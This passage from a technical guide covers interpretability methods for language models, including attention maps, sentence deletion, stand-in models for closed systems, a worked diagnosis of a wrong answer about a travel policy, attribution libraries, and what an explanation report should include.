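An attention map takes a single forward run, but the software may not keep the weights. Hugging Face's *Attention backends*, part of the documentation for the Transformers library, explains that the basic way of computing attention builds the full table of weights in memory. FlashAttention avoids this by working through the table in small blocks.

The full tables can be very large. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers of 32 heads, and for a text of 10,000 tokens each head's table has 100 million entries. At two bytes per entry, the tables take up 6.4 gigabytes per layer and about 205 gigabytes in total, more than ten times as much as the model's weights.

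To see only where the heads at the last position took information from, a researcher can keep one row of attention weights per head, about 20 megabytes in total, but rollout needs every row. The researcher can get the weights by switching to the basic method for a single run or, as AT2 does, by recomputing the necessary rows from saved internal vectors. The basic method rounds numbers slightly differently, so it is worth checking that the model still gives the same answer.

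### How much one model reveals about another

Without access to a closed model's weights, a researcher can study an open stand-in model and hope that the results carry over. Chlenski and colleagues tested this hope on their eleven models, which come from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families. Most of their results are for the yes/no questions, a benchmark called BoolQ. The figures below are median squared correlations between pairs of models, where 1 means that one model's scores predict the other's perfectly:

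| Comparison on BoolQ | Median |
|---|---|
| Answers (log-odds), all eleven models | 0.72 |
| Effects of deleting sentences, all eleven models | 0.45 |
| Effects of deleting sentences, five open models | 0.40 |
| Mean attention to each sentence, five open models | 0.90 |
| An open model's mean attention and another model's deletion effects | 0.002 |
| The same, ignoring the direction of the effects | 0.20 |
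| The same, ignoring direction, passage sentences only | 0.14 |

The open models had similar attention patterns but depended on different sentences. Attention also agreed more across models than deletion effects did on the other three benchmarks, which covered logical inference, ambiguous sentences and reading comprehension. Matching attention maps are therefore little evidence that two models rely on the same text.

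The 0.002 figure makes attention look less informative than it is, because deletion effects can be negative and attention weights cannot. When Chlenski and colleagues ignored the direction of the effects, attention explained 20 per cent of the variation in their size. Part of that came from the question, which received the most attention and had the largest effect. For the passage's sentences alone, attention explained 14 per cent, or 11 per cent after correcting for sentence length. Mean attention therefore gives a little information about how much a sentence matters, but almost none about which answer it supports.

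Similar caution applies to the 0.90, because it covers the whole prompt, including the instructions and the question, and there is no separate figure for the passage. Some of the agreement may come from the layout that all the prompts share.

The gap between 0.72 for answers and 0.45 for deletion effects is also partly an artefact. Two models that usually answer correctly will both have high log-odds on questions whose correct answer is "true" and low log-odds on those whose correct answer is "false", and this alone makes their answers correlate. Among the "true" questions, agreement was 0.50 for answers and 0.43 for deletion effects, and among the "false" questions it was 0.41 and 0.43. Agreement on answers is still useful for choosing a stand-in, because pairs of models that agreed more on answers nearly always agreed more on deletion effects too (rank correlation 0.94).

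Random variation does not explain the low agreement on deletion effects. Chlenski and colleagues ran every model five more times, and the least repeatable model, GPT-4o, had an average correlation of 0.95 between its runs.

### When a stand-in model works

The medians hide large differences between prompts. Chlenski and colleagues used Qwen 2.5-14B as a stand-in for GPT-4o and measured how strongly Qwen's answer to each question depended on a single sentence of the passage. In the third of prompts where this dependence was strongest, the same sentence had the most influence on both models' answers 82 per cent of the time. In the remaining prompts, this happened 47 per cent of the time.

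Guessing would have matched 29 per cent of the time in the favourable third. Picking the sentence that shared the most words with the question matched 63 per cent of the time, so many of these cases were easy. The pattern held for all six models run through an interface, with matches of 76 to 86 per cent in the favourable third and 43 to 53 per cent in the rest. Qwen's confidence did not help identify the favourable prompts. The match rate was slightly lower where Qwen was most confident, because a model can have high confidence in an answer that does not depend on any one sentence.

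A stand-in is less useful for explaining answers of "false", which often depend on something the passage doesn't mention and deleting text can't reveal. It is also a poor guide to another model's mistakes. When the other model was wrong and Qwen was right, the top sentences matched only 40 to 49 per cent of the time, even in the favourable third, compared with 66 to 80 per cent when both gave the same wrong answer. A stand-in that makes the same error is therefore a better choice for explaining a closed model's mistake.

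The stand-in model's result is best treated as a hypothesis to test on the closed model. If the interface returns log-probabilities, the test takes two calls, one for each version of the prompt. If it returns only text, the user has to run each version repeatedly and compare how often the answer appears. About 20 runs per version give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall from 90 to 50 per cent, but a fall from 90 to 80 per cent requires about 200.

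Even interfaces that provide log-probabilities may not provide them for every answer. Those used by Chlenski and colleagues returned only the 19 most likely tokens, so when a model was nearly certain of one answer, the other could be missing from the list. This affected 15 per cent of the deletions for GPT-4.1. Replacing the missing log-probabilities with an extreme value reduced the median agreement between open models and those behind an interface from 0.40 to 0.17. Leaving out the incomplete cases avoids that error but also excludes the prompts on which the model is most confident.

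### Diagnosing one wrong answer

Suppose a company uses an open model to answer questions about its travel policy, which has 40 sentences. Sentence 7 gives staff 60 days to claim expenses, but sentence 31 reduces this to 30 days for trips from 1 March. An employee asks about a trip in April, and the model answers, "You have 60 days." A suitable target is the log-odds of "60" over "30" after the words "You have", if each number is a single token. On the full text, the log-odds are 2.0.

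The first step is to remove each sentence in turn, which takes 41 runs. Suppose removing sentence 7 lowers the log-odds to −2.5, removing sentence 31 raises them to 3.1, and no other deletion changes them by more than 0.3. The wrong answer then depends on sentence 7, while sentence 31 counted against it but not enough to prevent it.

If the log-odds stayed near 2.0 without sentence 7, another sentence might repeat the old limit, or the model might have learned in training that such limits are often 60 days. Deleting every mention of 60 days would distinguish the two explanations. If deleting sentence 31 made no difference, the model probably did not use the new rule, and moving that sentence to the top of the document would show whether its position was the reason.

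Next, one forward and one backward run with AttnLRP give a score for each word. Suppose "60" has a high positive score, "30" has a negative one, and "from 1 March" is close to zero. Perhaps the new limit affected the answer, but the model did not connect its starting date with a trip in April. A score near zero can also come from a plateau, so the company could test this explanation by changing "for trips from 1 March" to "for all trips" and running the model again. If the log-odds fall below zero, the date was the obstacle. If they stay near 2.0, something else favors the old limit, such as its earlier place in the document, and the company could next try swapping the two sentences.

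Attention maps can suggest how "60" reached the answer. There are hundreds of heads, so it makes sense to rank them by attention times gradient and look at the top few. If two heads in the middle layers, at the position just before the number in the answer, put most of their weight on "60" in sentence 7, they may have copied it directly. If the top heads attended to the question or to a full stop instead, earlier layers might already have moved the number there.

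To test the direct route, the company blocks attention from the last position to sentence 7 in every head and layer. If the log-odds fall to −1.8, almost as far as when the sentence was absent, most of its effect passes straight to the last position. If they fall only to 1.7, most of the effect passes through other positions, even if the maps suggested otherwise, and the company next tests the question's attention to sentence 7. It also blocks attention to an irrelevant sentence of similar length to see how much of the change comes from the unnatural intervention.

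Blocking only the two selected heads is a stricter test of the map. A large effect would support the idea that they carried the number. A small effect could mean either that the heads do not matter or that other heads can do the same work.

A programming error can make blocking attention appear to have no effect. Transformers adds a numerical mask to the attention scores before the softmax, so a value of 0 leaves a position visible and minus infinity hides it. Hugging Face warns that people often supply ones and zeros instead, which hide nothing. The mask normally applies to all heads at once, so blocking attention in only two heads requires custom code. FlashAttention 2 does not accept such masks.

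The diagnosis takes about 50 forward runs and two backward runs, and it explains only one answer. To claim that the model generally overlooks starting dates, the company would have to repeat the "all trips" edit on many policies and questions. With a closed model, the company could still delete sentences and edit the text, but for the other steps it would need a stand-in model that also answers "60".

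### Current software

Captum is a general attribution library with special support for language models. Captum's *LLM Attribution Classes* lists feature ablation, Shapley values, LIME, Kernel SHAP and gradient methods. LIME and Kernel SHAP measure the input's effect only on the answer as a whole, while the other ablation methods can also measure its effect on each token of the answer. The ablation methods explain the answer's log-probability unless the user asks for its probability. If the user does not supply an answer, Captum has the model generate up to 25 tokens and explains those, so a long answer may be cut off.

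Inseq specialises in generated text. Its *Attribution Methods* lists Integrated Gradients and other gradient methods, attention weights, LIME, value zeroing and occlusion, which masks parts of the input. Inseq is therefore convenient for comparing all three families on one text. Restricting value zeroing to chosen heads is another way to test what an attention map suggests. BertViz draws attention maps for individual heads but does not compute attributions.

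Interpreto, the newer library by Poché and colleagues, has ten attribution methods for classifiers and text generators. It also includes two deletion-style tests and lets users score tokens, words or sentences. Poché and colleagues compare it with four other libraries and mark Captum as lacking this choice, but Chlenski and colleagues used Captum to divide their prompts into sentences and words.

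Interpreto also multiplies gradients by the input unless the user turns this off, even in its "Saliency" method. Elsewhere, that name often means the gradient alone. The gradient alone and the gradient times the input gave very different results in the planted-token test on BERT, so users need to know which one they are looking at.

For answers based on several retrieved documents, IBM's *MExGen for Retrieval Augmented Generation* demonstrates a two-stage search that scores whole documents first, then a mixture of documents and single sentences. With leave-one-out, ten documents of 50 sentences each would normally take 501 runs. Scoring the documents first and dividing only the top two into sentences would take about 120. The two-stage search could miss a fact that appears in two documents. IBM's *MExGen for Summarization* shows that the software works with models on the user's own machine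 or on a server.

*Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (2026) presents an interface for non-specialists. The interface uses Inseq to compute a heatmap by saliency, Integrated Gradients or occlusion, and a second language model describes the heatmap in words. It can also search the training data of OLMo, an open model, for documents similar to the text. Similarity alone doesn't prove that a document influenced the answer, and a fluent description can make a weak attribution more convincing than it should be.

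### What an explanation should report

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that use feature attribution. It is not an agreed standard, but its main items apply equally well to attention maps and ablations. For the travel policy, a short report could cover five points:

- **Target:** the log-odds of "60" over "30" after "You have", with the exact model, prompt and question.
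- **Unit:** sentences for the deletions and tokens for AttnLRP.
- **Baseline:** the same text with one sentence deleted, not masked or replaced.
- **Aggregation:** signed scores, with no averaging over output tokens, and the rule used to select the heads.
- **Uncertainty:** changes of up to 0.3 from deleting other sentences, and a single document tested.

Aggregation is easy to overlook because coloured text doesn't show how the scores were combined. In an example from *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs*, eight input units and six output tokens produce 48 scores, so a picture with eight colours must combine or omit most of them. Combining attention heads raises the same problem. When Chlenski and colleagues compared ways to combine them, rollout had a squared correlation of at most 0.054 with the mean or the maximum. Sarpong and Commey also ask researchers to state whether they removed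 the signs, rescaled the scores or hid small ones.

For methods that use random samples, the report should give the number of runs and how much the scores vary between them. Sarpong and Commey would add a test with randomised model weights, measures of faithfulness and stability, and the known weaknesses that apply to the case.

The same details help when two tools disagree. Sarpong and Commey recommend checking first that both explain the same output and score the same units, then comparing their baselines and their definitions of a missing word. The researcher should next rerun each method with more samples or points to see how much its scores still change. The researcher should report that the methods themselves conflict only if the disagreement remains after all these checks.

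For a model accessed through an interface, the report should also include the date of the runs. Chlenski and colleagues got identical results from Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite in all five repeat runs, but the deletion effects correlated at only 0.925 with those from about two months earlier, apparently because the provider had changed the model or how it ran.
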